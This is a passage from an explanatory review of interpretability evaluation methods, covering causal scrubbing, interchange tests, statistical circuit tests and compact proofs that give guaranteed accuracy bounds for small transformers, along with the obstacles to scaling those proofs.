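Early interchange tests changed one node at a time and failed to reject some false hypotheses. Suppose five identical nodes each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority verdict. A false hypothesis says that two nodes check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both. Its interpretation answers true if at least four checks succeed. Changing any one node gives the same answer in the network and the interpretation, so the early tests accept the hypothesis. Now suppose the data are 1, 7 and 18 in equal proportions, so the network answers true a third of the time. When causal scrubbing starts from 7, it may run either of the first two nodes on 18 instead, and either of the next two on 1, because the hypothesis treats these inputs as equivalent for those nodes. Over these random replacements,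 the network answers true with probability 11/16, which lowers the overall average from 1/3 to 11/48. Later interchange tests change several nodes at once and also reject this hypothesis.

Both methods test a hypothesis by the final output, so it can include invented steps that don't affect that output. Causal abstraction has a further weakness when researchers train a map to find where a network encodes a feature. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can take any form, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be perfectly aligned with any network. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can extract any feature of the input from it. In experiments that included the name-completion task, such maps were nearly perfectly accurate even on networks with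 random weights, and they also worked on unseen test data.

An obvious precaution is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear encodings in small recurrent networks. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but they could miss a feature that a model encodes non-linearly. Causal scrubbing doesn't learn a map, so this proof doesn't apply to it, but its users have a similar freedom in how they rewrite the network's graph.

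### The dispute over partial scores

Redwood Research's final scores were 72% for the parenthesis classifier and 86% for induction. A few months later, Redwood's Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the project was having believed he knew how to interpret such numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored something like 95%, but he didn't know whether lower scores meant that an explanation was good enough for alignment work or too incomplete to be useful.

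He later became more pessimistic. In a retrospective review, he described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade Redwood to abandon the field within months. He considered very faithful explanations infeasible for anything but toy models, and thought nobody had ever produced one. He therefore no longer saw measures of faithfulness as very important, and preferred to judge techniques by how well they performed on practical tasks.

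Lawrence Chan, another of the inventors, agreed with much of this but thought the review understated how much people had used the method. It had worked reasonably well on very small models. He had used his own version to check an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and the explanation held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. Chan also thought that few people had adopted the method partly because it often returned low scores.

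When the method came out, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda worried instead that it might set too strict a standard for what counts as a genuine circuit. The parenthesis experiment gives this concern some support, because several modest errors, rather than one large one, lowered its score.

Chan's examples are consistent with Shlegeris's pessimism, which was about larger models. Nanda's worry is also consistent with false hypotheses scoring 100%, since a test can be too harsh on nearly correct explanations and still miss some wrong ones. The score has been most useful for comparing hypotheses about the same network, which hasn't required anyone to decide what score is high enough. Comparing scores gave a sensible ranking of the orders of addition and helped Redwood find details missing from the standard account of induction.

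### Statistical tests of six circuits

One way to give a score meaning is to compare it with what chance would produce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for six circuits. Two came from artificial transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, and four from trained transformers. They tested three properties:

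- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on about half of the inputs, within ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model has no statistical relation to the original model's performance.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no connection whose removal matters as little as the removal of a random, presumably useless one.

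| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: proportion of a given token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

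Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, but each was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Both also included unnecessary connections, since the team could remove about 20% of those in the name-completion circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Causal scrubbing generally wouldn't penalize this, because listing extra parts as important only reduces the number of swaps.

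The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that does even slightly worse than the model on every input fails. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the test didn't detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often real problems go undetected. They found that removing either GPT-2 circuit could do more damage than removing the whole model when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt with key words changed. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not, on its own, a reliable measure of its quality.

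### When many explanations pass

Even a perfect score does not rule out other explanations that would do as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether two bits differ. It contained 85 circuits that could each do the task perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

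The team also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, as judged by interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm. Incompatible accounts of the same network thus passed causal tests at their strictest setting.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't narrow the choice to one.

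These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. They also tested circuits by deleting everything else, not by resampling, so their counts don't show how many hypotheses would pass causal scrubbing. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds a similar problem in pretrained language models from three families. Its experiments tested every subset of selected groups of neurons on natural-language questions, and sometimes more than one group was sufficient for an answer.

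Multiple explanations may be harmless if they all support the same predictions, as two formulations of classical mechanics do. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven defensible choices in how researchers find and evaluate circuits, and tested whether the resulting circuits were functionally interchangeable. They were not, so the choice between them could affect what a developer tells a regulator about a model.

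Current scoring practice does little to settle that choice. Researchers still mostly validate circuits by intervening on them, including in recent work on attribution graphs, which trace influences through simplified replacements for a network's MLPs. *Explanation Multiplicity* uses four measures, including sufficiency (how well the selected parts alone reproduce the output) and comprehensiveness (how much the output changes without them). Earlier research showed that both scores can rise even when the model's predictions and the explanation stay the same.

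## How a compact proof turns an explanation into a guaranteed bound

A researcher uses an explanation of the network to decide which calculations a compact proof can skip. Wherever skipping them leaves the network's behavior uncertain, the researcher assumes whatever would hurt performance most. The resulting lower bound on performance is therefore true even if the explanation is wrong, though it may be too low to be useful. Causal scrubbing doesn't offer this protection, because a false hypothesis can get a perfect score.

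### A computation and an argument

A compact proof establishes that the network's average score, E[f(x)], is at least some number b. Gross and colleagues build each proof from two parts:

- C is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number.
- Q is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true average score, whatever the weights are.

Running C on a particular network produces b, and Q shows that b is a valid bound. Jason Gross, the lead author, explained in Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that C is an ordinary program and that the team worked out Q with pen and paper. He said a researcher could also write both in software that checks proofs.

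The explanation guides the design of C but is not a premise of Q, because Q has to hold for every possible set of weights. Suppose a researcher designs C for networks that find the largest number in a list by attending to it. Running the same C on a network that attends to the smallest number would still give a valid bound, but probably one close to zero.

The published proofs are not quite complete. Q concerns exact real numbers, but computers round their results. The team left this difference for later work and expected existing methods to handle it. The paper also only sketches some arguments behind its shortest proofs.

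### Length and tightness

A proof's length is roughly the number of operations needed to run C, because a full record of those operations is much longer than Q. Its tightness is b divided by the true average score, so a perfect bound has a tightness of 1.

An empty proof does no computation and gives a lower bound of 0, because accuracy can't be negative. A brute-force proof runs the network on every input and gives its exact accuracy. Between these extremes, a proof can run the network on some inputs and count the rest as wrong, which requires no knowledge of how the network works. If the network is always right and all inputs are equally likely, checking half of them proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation is useful if it gives a higher bound than this method does for the same amount of computation.

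A proof's length measures how hard it is to check, not how hard it is to find. It doesn't include the time researchers spend studying the network or the work of searching for numbers that make the proof easier.

Measuring both a proof's length and the tightness of its bound identifies some trivial explanations. The hypothesis that every detail of the input matters scores 100% in causal scrubbing, but it leads only to a brute-force proof. Gross gave Filan the opposite example, "It computes the maximum", which is short and may describe a network's output perfectly. But it doesn't explain how the network computes that output, so it provides no way to avoid checking every input.

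### How an explanation removes cases

The network that copies the first of three bits shows how an explanation shortens a proof. Suppose it computes the score 4x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2 from the bits and outputs 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. The explanation is that only the first bit matters. A proof based on it uses pessimal ablation, which sets the other two bits to their most harmful values.

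If the first bit is 1, the lowest possible score is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. This is positive, so the network outputs 1 on all four strings that begin with 1. If the first bit is 0, the highest possible score is 1 − 2 = −1, so it outputs 0 on the other four. These two calculations determine the output on all eight strings. The first bit matches the majority on six of them, so the bound is 6/8, which is the network's exact accuracy.

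Now suppose the third bit's weight is −2.5 instead of −1. The network still copies the first bit on every string except 101, and its true accuracy is 5/8. But when the first bit is 1, the lowest possible score is −0.5. The proof therefore can't guarantee an output of 1 on any of the four strings that begin with 1, so it counts all four as wrong, and the bound falls to 3/8.

A longer proof can recover some of this loss. A proof that splits the strings beginning with 1 by their third bit can show that the network outputs 1 on 100 and 110. The answer for 110 is right, so three calculations give a bound of 4/8. Checking all eight strings gives the exact value of 5/8.

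In causal scrubbing, the second and third bits would come from other strings, and a rare harmful combination would have little effect on the average. A proof can't rely on harmful combinations being rare unless it includes a way to count them. It may even have to allow for combinations that never occur. Checking a set that contains every real input plus some impossible ones is often easier than checking the real inputs alone, and a guarantee for that set also covers the real inputs.

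### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and a residual stream 32 numbers wide. The team chose four numbers because this was the longest input for which brute force was feasible. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The networks' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 0.9992.

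At the last position, the logits are the sum of what the attention head contributes and what the last number contributes directly. The team studied three parts of this calculation:

- **Where the head attends.** The head bases its attention weights on a score for each number. The score hardly depends on the last number, which supplies the query, but it rises steadily with the size of the number the head is looking at. Each increase of 1 in that number raises the score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If a sequence contains both 40 and 39, for example, 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention.
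- **What the head writes.** When the head attends to a number, it mostly raises the logit for that same number. This copying works for every number above about 6. All four numbers in a sequence are 6 or below only about once in 7,000 sequences.
- **What the last number contributes directly.** This contribution is small and makes little difference to the answer.

The order of the numbers barely matters either. When the team removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy changed from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

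The network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. The team found this with standard interpretability methods before writing any proofs, then confirmed it with measurements across all 151 networks.

### Replacing sequences with purer ones

The first compact proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average, which can't be more extreme than the most extreme value that goes into it. On its own, this fact gives a bound of 0%, because the worst possible average puts all its weight on a number other than the largest. The proof must therefore limit the weights to ones close to what the network could produce.

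It does this by comparing each sequence with "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. For example, two pure versions of the sequence 10, 25, 50, 30 are 10, 10, 50, 30 and 25, 25, 50, 30. Gross and colleagues prove that the head's contribution in favor of any wrong answer on the original sequence lies between its contributions on the two pure ones. So if the network would answer 50 on both pure sequences, it must also answer 50 on the original. The proof assumes the worst case for the small effects of position.

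A few checks can therefore cover many sequences. For example, 7,500 sequences end in 30, have 50 as their largest number, and contain 50 exactly once. The 50 can be in any of three places, and each of the two remaining numbers can be anything from 0 to 49, which gives 3 × 50² sequences. The proof needs only 50 checks, one for each value that could fill both remaining places. If 48 of the values pass, the proof certifies 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences. The other 588 count as wrong, although the network may be right on many of them.

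About 179,000 of these checks replace 16.8 million runs of the network over all possible inputs. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because each check involves a combination of three numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Gross told Filan that the proof needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, while everything else can go into the error terms.

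The amount of computation saved grows quickly with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

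Because the proof bounds separate groups of sequences before combining them, researchers can also change how much each group counts. They could give more weight to rare sequences or compute a bound under another distribution. The argument would stay the same, but the overall bound could be poor if the new distribution favored sequences for which the proof gives no useful bound.

### Shorter proofs

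To make the proof shorter still, the team had to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They used three main methods.

The first is to treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group. In the network the team examined most closely, attending fully to a smaller number could favor a wrong answer by about 43 logits. But the head gives smaller numbers little attention, so this shrinks to about 13 logits for a number one below the maximum, 1.1 for three below, and 0.3 for four below. Copying the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 logits. Numbers close to the maximum therefore matter individually, but the proof can assume the worst about the rest without weakening the bound much.

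For each combination of largest number, last number and how many numbers are below the largest, the proof includes a minimum gap between the largest number and the smaller ones, usually 1 to 5. It checks the worst case among sequences whose smaller numbers are all at least that far below the largest, and counts the rest, about 6.9% of all sequences, as wrong. The most obvious way to find the right gaps takes longer than brute force, but this doesn't lengthen the proof, which only has to list the gaps and check that they work.

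The second method, which the team calls the "mean+diff" trick, gives a better estimate of the worst case for a sum. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one has two parts. The first depends on x and y, and the second on y and z:

| Part of the lead | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First part, x = 1 | 11 | 1 |
| First part, x = 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Second part, z = 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Second part, z = 2 | −9 | 1 |

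The smallest possible lead is 1, so the right answer always wins. To save work, a proof might minimize each part separately and add the results, which gives 1 − 10 = −9. This bound is far too low because the first part is smallest when y is 2 and the second when y is 1, and y cannot be both.

The trick relies on the first part depending much more on y than on x. Averaging it over x gives 11.5 when y is 1 and 1.5 when y is 2. Adding these averages to the second part gives a minimum of 1.5. The first part is never more than 0.5 below its average, so the lead must be at least 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the true minimum. With 64 possible values for each variable, this means checking a few tables of 4,096 pairs instead of 262,144 triples. The bound isn't always exact, and if the first part varied greatly with x, the trick could make it worse.

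The third method is low-rank approximation. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table that is nearly rank one. In a rank-one table, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so 128 numbers specify all 4,096 entries. The rank-one part of the attention table is about 620 times as strong as the next component. A proof can calculate this part exactly and bound the effect of the rest. To save work, it has to find that bound without computing the whole table, which introduces worst-case errors that can compound.

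### What the proofs guaranteed

By combining these methods in different ways, the team produced 100 sub-cubic proof strategies, in addition to the cubic and brute-force proofs. The main results, averaged over the 151 networks, were as follows:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2^25 |
| Best sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| The same, without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2^21 |
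| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2^22 |
| Low-rank direct contribution | 0.633 | 2^21 |
| Both low-rank | 0.610 | 2^21 |
| Low-rank attention, with the cheapest limit on what is left over | 0.316 | 2^21 |

The cubic proof is the clearest success. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Someone with no understanding of the network could run it on less than 0.01% of the sequences with the same number of operations.

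Shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee much more. The best sub-cubic proof takes about 16 times fewer operations than the cubic one, but its guarantee is 25 points lower. The low-rank proofs aren't shorter than the best sub-cubic proof at this network size. They reduce the work for attention or the direct contribution, which would matter more in a larger network, but the team found no way to avoid calculating the full table of what the head copies.

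Some approximations reduced the guaranteed accuracy to almost zero. A low-rank approximation of the direct contribution, with a cruder limit on its error, gave a guarantee of 0.0000034, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. The direct contribution has little effect on the network's real answers, but the bound is low because the proof had to allow for much more harm than the contribution causes.

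### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

To test whether shorter proofs use more understanding, the team needed a measure of understanding that didn't depend on proof length. They defined unexplained dimensionality as the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior fully if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were correct.

Brute force assumes no structure. It treats the network as a table of 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million sequences, so its unexplained dimensionality is about 2^30. The cubic proof divides the network into separate tables for attention, copying, position and the direct contribution, which together have only about 2^14 entries. The sub-cubic proofs in the table above have between 2^12 and 2^13 unexplained dimensions.

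Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which fits the claim that shortening a proof takes understanding. The relationship is partly built into the measure, though, because a proof has to compute and check the values its assumptions leave open. Unexplained dimensionality also doesn't measure whether those assumptions are accurate. The proof that uses low-rank attention and the least computation to bound what is left over has only about 2^12 unexplained dimensions, but it guarantees correct answers on less than a third of inputs.

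The team's other evidence came from their attempts to shorten proofs. They could not shorten the copying table, which they attributed partly to not understanding how the network implements it. They also learned some details from proofs that worked. For example, replacing the direct contribution with its average over all possible last numbers hardly changed the bound, so this contribution can't depend much on the last number. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights about the network.

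### Whether faithful explanations give tighter bounds

Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds, but they also tended to be shorter, and shorter proofs give up accuracy. A fair test of whether understanding loosens the bound has to compare proofs of the same length.

The 151 networks made this possible because their attention tables are all nearly rank one, but some are closer than others. The rank-one explanation is more faithful when the table is closer to rank one. The team applied the same strategies to every network and compared the tightness of each bound with the strength of the rank-one part relative to the next component.

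Networks with a stronger rank-one part tended to have tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for a strategy that limits the leftover part of attention with a standard matrix decomposition. For that strategy, a linear fit explained 41% of the variation in tightness between networks (R² = 0.41). In further tests with longer inputs and a larger vocabulary, it explained 22% to 42%. The effect is small. The ratio averages about 620, and an increase of 100 goes with an increase of only about 0.02 in tightness.

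This is evidence that the bound depends on how well an explanation fits a network, not just on the length of the proof. Some dependence was almost inevitable, because the proof subtracts a worst-case allowance for whatever the rank-one approximation leaves out. The correlation also covers only one feature of very similar networks, and most of the variation in tightness has other causes.

The test applied the same explanation to every network, and only the accuracy of that explanation varied. It did not compare rival explanations of the same network, so the results don't show that the explanation with the tighter bound would be the more faithful one.

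A low bound is especially hard to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, or the proof may handle a good explanation clumsily. The mean+diff trick raised the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 without changing the networks or the basic account of how they find the largest number. Gross recalled in the interview with Filan that replacing the attention table with its rank-one part seemed to improve the network's performance slightly. By the usual test of ablation, the rest of the table isn't useful, but a proof still has to show that it doesn't hurt performance.

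## Why proofs loosen as networks grow

Suppose a calculation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each of size 0.001. They add up to 10 if they all have the same sign. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. It exceeds 0.5 less than once in a million tries. A proof that uses only the size of the terms still has to allow for an error of 10.

The worst case grows in proportion to the number of terms, but the typical total grows only with its square root, so the difference between them widens as terms are added. For a million terms of size 0.001, the worst case is 1,000 and the typical total is 1. Gross and colleagues consider leftovers like these a key obstacle to compact proofs. They call them structureless, because they have no known pattern that a proof could use to show that they cancel.

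### Four small errors multiplied together

Structureless errors compound in the network that finds the largest of four numbers. Its table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, which are tables of weights. Two encode the numbers, and the other two turn those encodings into queries and keys. The team separated out the strongest patterns in each matrix and calculated their effect exactly. The remainder looked like random noise, and a proof has to establish a maximum for how much this noise could raise one number's score relative to another's.

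In the network the team examined most closely, the true limit is just under 1.85. This does little harm, since the scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale. But the limit that a proof can establish depends on how much of the multiplication it includes:

| How the proof limits the leftover | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and compare the entries | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and assume the worst about the last step | 5.7 |
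| Multiply all four and use the largest stretch of the result | 10.7 |
| Use the largest stretch of each matrix separately | 43 |
| Use the largest differences within each matrix separately | 97 |
| Use the overall size of each matrix separately | 2,732 |

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. The largest stretches of the four matrices are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. Using 30 assumes that the direction one matrix stretches most is also the direction the next one stretches most. The matrices don't line up this way, and the largest stretch of their product is only 7.6. But the team knew this only from multiplying the matrices, which is the work the shorter proof was supposed to avoid.

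With a limit of 97, the proof has to allow for the head paying more attention to a number 13 below the largest than to the largest itself. A limit of 2,732 makes the attention scores useless to the proof, because the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. Gross and colleagues describe the guarantee from approximating each matrix separately as trivial. Their best version of this approach, which uses the limit of 97, did somewhat better but still cut the average guarantee by more than half.

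Filan asked Gross what was wrong with just multiplying the matrices, which takes far less computation than checking every input. Gross agreed that the multiplication isn't so bad, even in a large network. The difficulty comes from non-linear steps between the matrices. Many neurons, for example, output zero whenever their input is negative. The effect of such a step depends on the input, so no single product covers every case. A proof that considers every combination of cases may be no shorter than one that runs the network on every input. In their slides on the work, Gross and colleagues list exponential growth with the number of layers among the open problems.

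### ARC's case against proof

ARC helped fund the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It argues that a proof must account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behavior. Each of these adds an error term, for which the proof must use the worst-case value.

In one of ARC's examples, a neuron in an early layer of an image classifier detects curves, and a neuron in a later layer uses its output to detect them too. Researchers who find the connection between the two would normally accept it as an explanation. To guarantee anything about the later neuron, they would also have to prove that no third neuron detects the same curves and cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers generally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone has found one.

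ARC regards this as a case of a more general problem, which is that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. It gave four examples in 2024 of facts that seem to result from a lack of structure and whose proofs people considered out of reach:

- **The digits of π.** Every digit seems to appear equally often, as it would in a random sequence.
- **The Collatz conjecture.** Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one. Repeating this always seems to lead to 1.
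- **Cryptographic hash functions.** These scramble their input so thoroughly that the output looks random.
- **Gas in a room.** In a formal model of moving particles, the gas should spread out evenly.

AI systems have since solved several famous open problems, so these facts may not stay "out of reach". But ARC's argument relies on the contrast between how hard they are to prove and how easy they are to explain, not on their remaining unproven. In the Collatz process, for instance, if the numbers behave as though they were random, each tripling is followed by two halvings on average, so the number tends to shrink by about a quarter each time. This explains why the process reaches 1, but it doesn't rule out a starting number for which it never does.

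The Collatz conjecture covers infinitely many numbers, so nobody can prove it by checking them all. For a network with a finite set of inputs, however, a brute-force proof always exists, so the question is whether there is also a proof short enough to be practical. An example about infinitely many numbers can't settle that. The experiments on small networks are more direct evidence, and they support ARC to the extent that guarantees became much weaker as the proofs became shorter.

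### Changing the network to suit the proof

Gross told Filan in 2025 that he had not yet found any fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs. His main proposal was to change the network by training it further. Some of the network's noise does nothing useful anywhere, and further training might suppress that noise until its worst case no longer matters.

Other noise is a side effect of a useful way that networks often represent features, as directions in the space of activations. Directions that are nearly at right angles interfere with each other very little. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, but proving this for a particular set means comparing every pair. A million features would require about 500 billion comparisons, and Gross said that a faster general method would have required solving open problems in theoretical computer science.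 He suggested choosing the directions by a systematic rule, so that a short argument could bound the interference between all of them at once.

Gross didn't expect compact proofs for deployed models that nobody had retrained for this purpose. He thought the most anyone could do was run the model on nearly every input and merge a few nearly identical cases, such as texts that differ only in how they capitalize a word. He thought almost any more complicated explanation available at the time would make the bound too loose to be useful. He was more optimistic about high-stakes uses, where developers might be willing to change the model.

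Neither he nor ARC expects useful proofs about today's large models as they are, so their disagreement is about whether developers could build a capable model that is easier to prove things about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed a paper on this approach, by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, as forthcoming in 2025. Its title describes fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation as a step toward scaling compact proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also wrote that year that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

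### Proofs about clock arithmetic

The network that finds the largest number has no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes*, by Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross, extends the method to networks that have one. These networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding the numbers corresponds to adding the angles. Earlier researchers had worked this out but had not explained the MLP, whose weights looked fairly random. The new study found that the MLP approximates an integral, or the area under a curve. The total area of a row of boxes drawn under the curve gives an estimate of the integral, and each neuron supplies one box.

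The curve repeats after one full turn of the circle, so its total area is the same wherever the measurement starts. The team used this symmetry to treat every possible answer as a version of the same case. A proof then mainly has to show that the estimated area is greater than zero.

This made the proof very short. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights times the number of inputs. For the MLP, the new proof takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights plus the number of inputs. That is about as short as a proof can be if it has to look at every weight and every input once.

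But Gross described the bounds as "kind of bad". The team understands where the network puts its boxes, but not why those positions give such an accurate total. Some boxes are too large and others too small, and the errors mostly cancel. If each of 100 boxes is off by 0.01, a proof that doesn't account for the cancellation has to allow for a total error of 1. So the part of this network that the team couldn't compress was the error in the MLP's approximation. Gross concluded more generally that non-linear steps are the hardest part of a network to compress and deserve the most attention.

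### Proofs about group operations

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross studied networks trained on a more general kind of arithmetic, in which the network combines operations from a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. The network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of two contradictory explanations comes from this task.

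Gross told Filan that the proof has two parts. The first describes an idealized network with perfectly regular weights and calculates how far a real network could depart from it and still give the right answer. This takes very little work. The second measures how far the real weights are from the ideal ones, which takes about as much work as running the network several times. Essentially all of the proof's length comes from this second part, so the difference between the ideal and actual weights was hard to compress.

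Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A biologist might describe the processes that cause growth, but a proof would also have to show that the body contains no poison, not even one that kills in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers mostly study the structure that produces a behavior and spend little time ruling out things that could disrupt it.

The group study also compared different explanations of the same network, which the work on the largest of four numbers had not done. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of the group networks gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length, as should happen under a good standard. Gross also said that the methods for bounding errors in matrix products carried over unchanged from the first study to both later ones, so researchers may not need to reinvent this part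 of the proof for every network.

### Building a proof from learned features

In all of these studies, researchers had to work out a proof by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to produce a proof from a crosscoder, which researchers can train on any model. A crosscoder describes a network's activations at many layers at once, using a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 features and covered 17 places in the model.

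The proof first calculates how well the model would perform if the crosscoder's description were exactly right. It then has to limit how far the real activations could be from that description, one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ (largest magnification by the layer × error before it) + new error from the layer

The first term compounds across layers. If each layer can at most double an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1,000 over twenty layers. The real network may never magnify errors this much, but the proof has to allow for it unless the explanation rules it out.

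The second term depends on how features interact. The proof saves work by handling features separately instead of running every input through the network. It therefore assumes that one dominant feature determines what each neuron does on a given input, and counts the other features' contributions as error. This assumption is poor in an ordinary crosscoder, because the dominant feature supplies only 30% of the total contribution on average.

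The researchers then penalized the crosscoder during training for spreading a neuron's input over several features. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in the crosscoder's accuracy, and to 92% when they accepted a 25% larger error. In one test on the second layer, they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron. A penalized crosscoder retained 63% of its full performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The trade-off looked similar in a family of other language models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand.

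These improvements are experimental averages, not guarantees. The bound was informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model, meaning it guaranteed nothing useful there. The researchers expected this, since a crosscoder lists features but not their interactions. They have an explicit formula for the interactions only in MLP layers. They have begun analyzing attention, but still need a separate analysis of layer normalization, which rescales activations. They expect better bounds to generally require longer proofs.

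It is also uncertain how much computation the method saves. Early in the project, Gross told Filan that checking pairs of features takes work proportional to the square of the number of features. He acknowledged that the method might take as much computation as brute force.

### What conventional verification proves

Computer scientists were proving facts about neural networks long before anyone proposed compact proofs. According to Gross and colleagues in 2024, most of this work concerns local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. A typical theorem might state that an image classifier still recognizes a certain photograph of a dog when every pixel changes by up to 1%, but it wouldn't cover other photographs.

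Interval propagation, a common method, starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of values each neuron could take, layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, two neurons both copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't keep track of the fact that the two copies are equal. Such errors accumulate with depth, as they do in compact proofs.

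Another method divides the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. This preserves more information, but 30 neurons that can each be on or off already allow more than a billion combinations.

These methods calculate with the network's trained weights, but researchers tend to design them from its architecture alone, so nobody has to understand what the network has learned. This makes them easier to automate, and they can provide guarantees near chosen inputs. But local guarantees give a global one only if their ranges together cover all the inputs that matter. Compact proofs are meant to establish a global statement directly. A third line of research proves bounds on how well networks from a given training procedure will generalize, but those bounds usually apply to the procedure rather than to one trained network.

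### What AI theorem provers change

In early 2025, Gross told Filan that leading AI models were nearly good enough to write proofs about ordinary software. Such proofs tend to be long and tedious but need little deep reasoning. He expected the remaining difficulties to be mostly engineering. By late 2026, AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of major results in mathematics and computer science.

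This greatly reduces the work of finding a proof, but a compact proof's length measures only the work of checking it. An AI system could therefore make compact proofs much easier to produce without making the shortest possible one any shorter.

Easier searching could still lead to better bounds, because some of the looseness in the published proofs comes from human limits. The mean+diff trick alone doubled one guarantee, and an AI system might find many more such methods. It could also rewrite the pen-and-paper parts of the proofs so that software can check them, which Gross and colleagues list as another open problem.

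AI systems also make longer proofs acceptable. People who verify software by hand typically write 10 to 100 lines of proof for every line of the program. Gross argued that this matters much less when the proofs take computing time instead of expert labor. A proof about a neural network might likewise be useful even if it is far too long for anyone to read, provided that a computer can check it. But brute force on the network that finds the largest of 20 numbers takes about 2^148 operations. A checker that could handle proofs a thousand times longer would reduce the required saving by a factor of only about 2^10, so the proof would still have to be enormously shorter than brute force.

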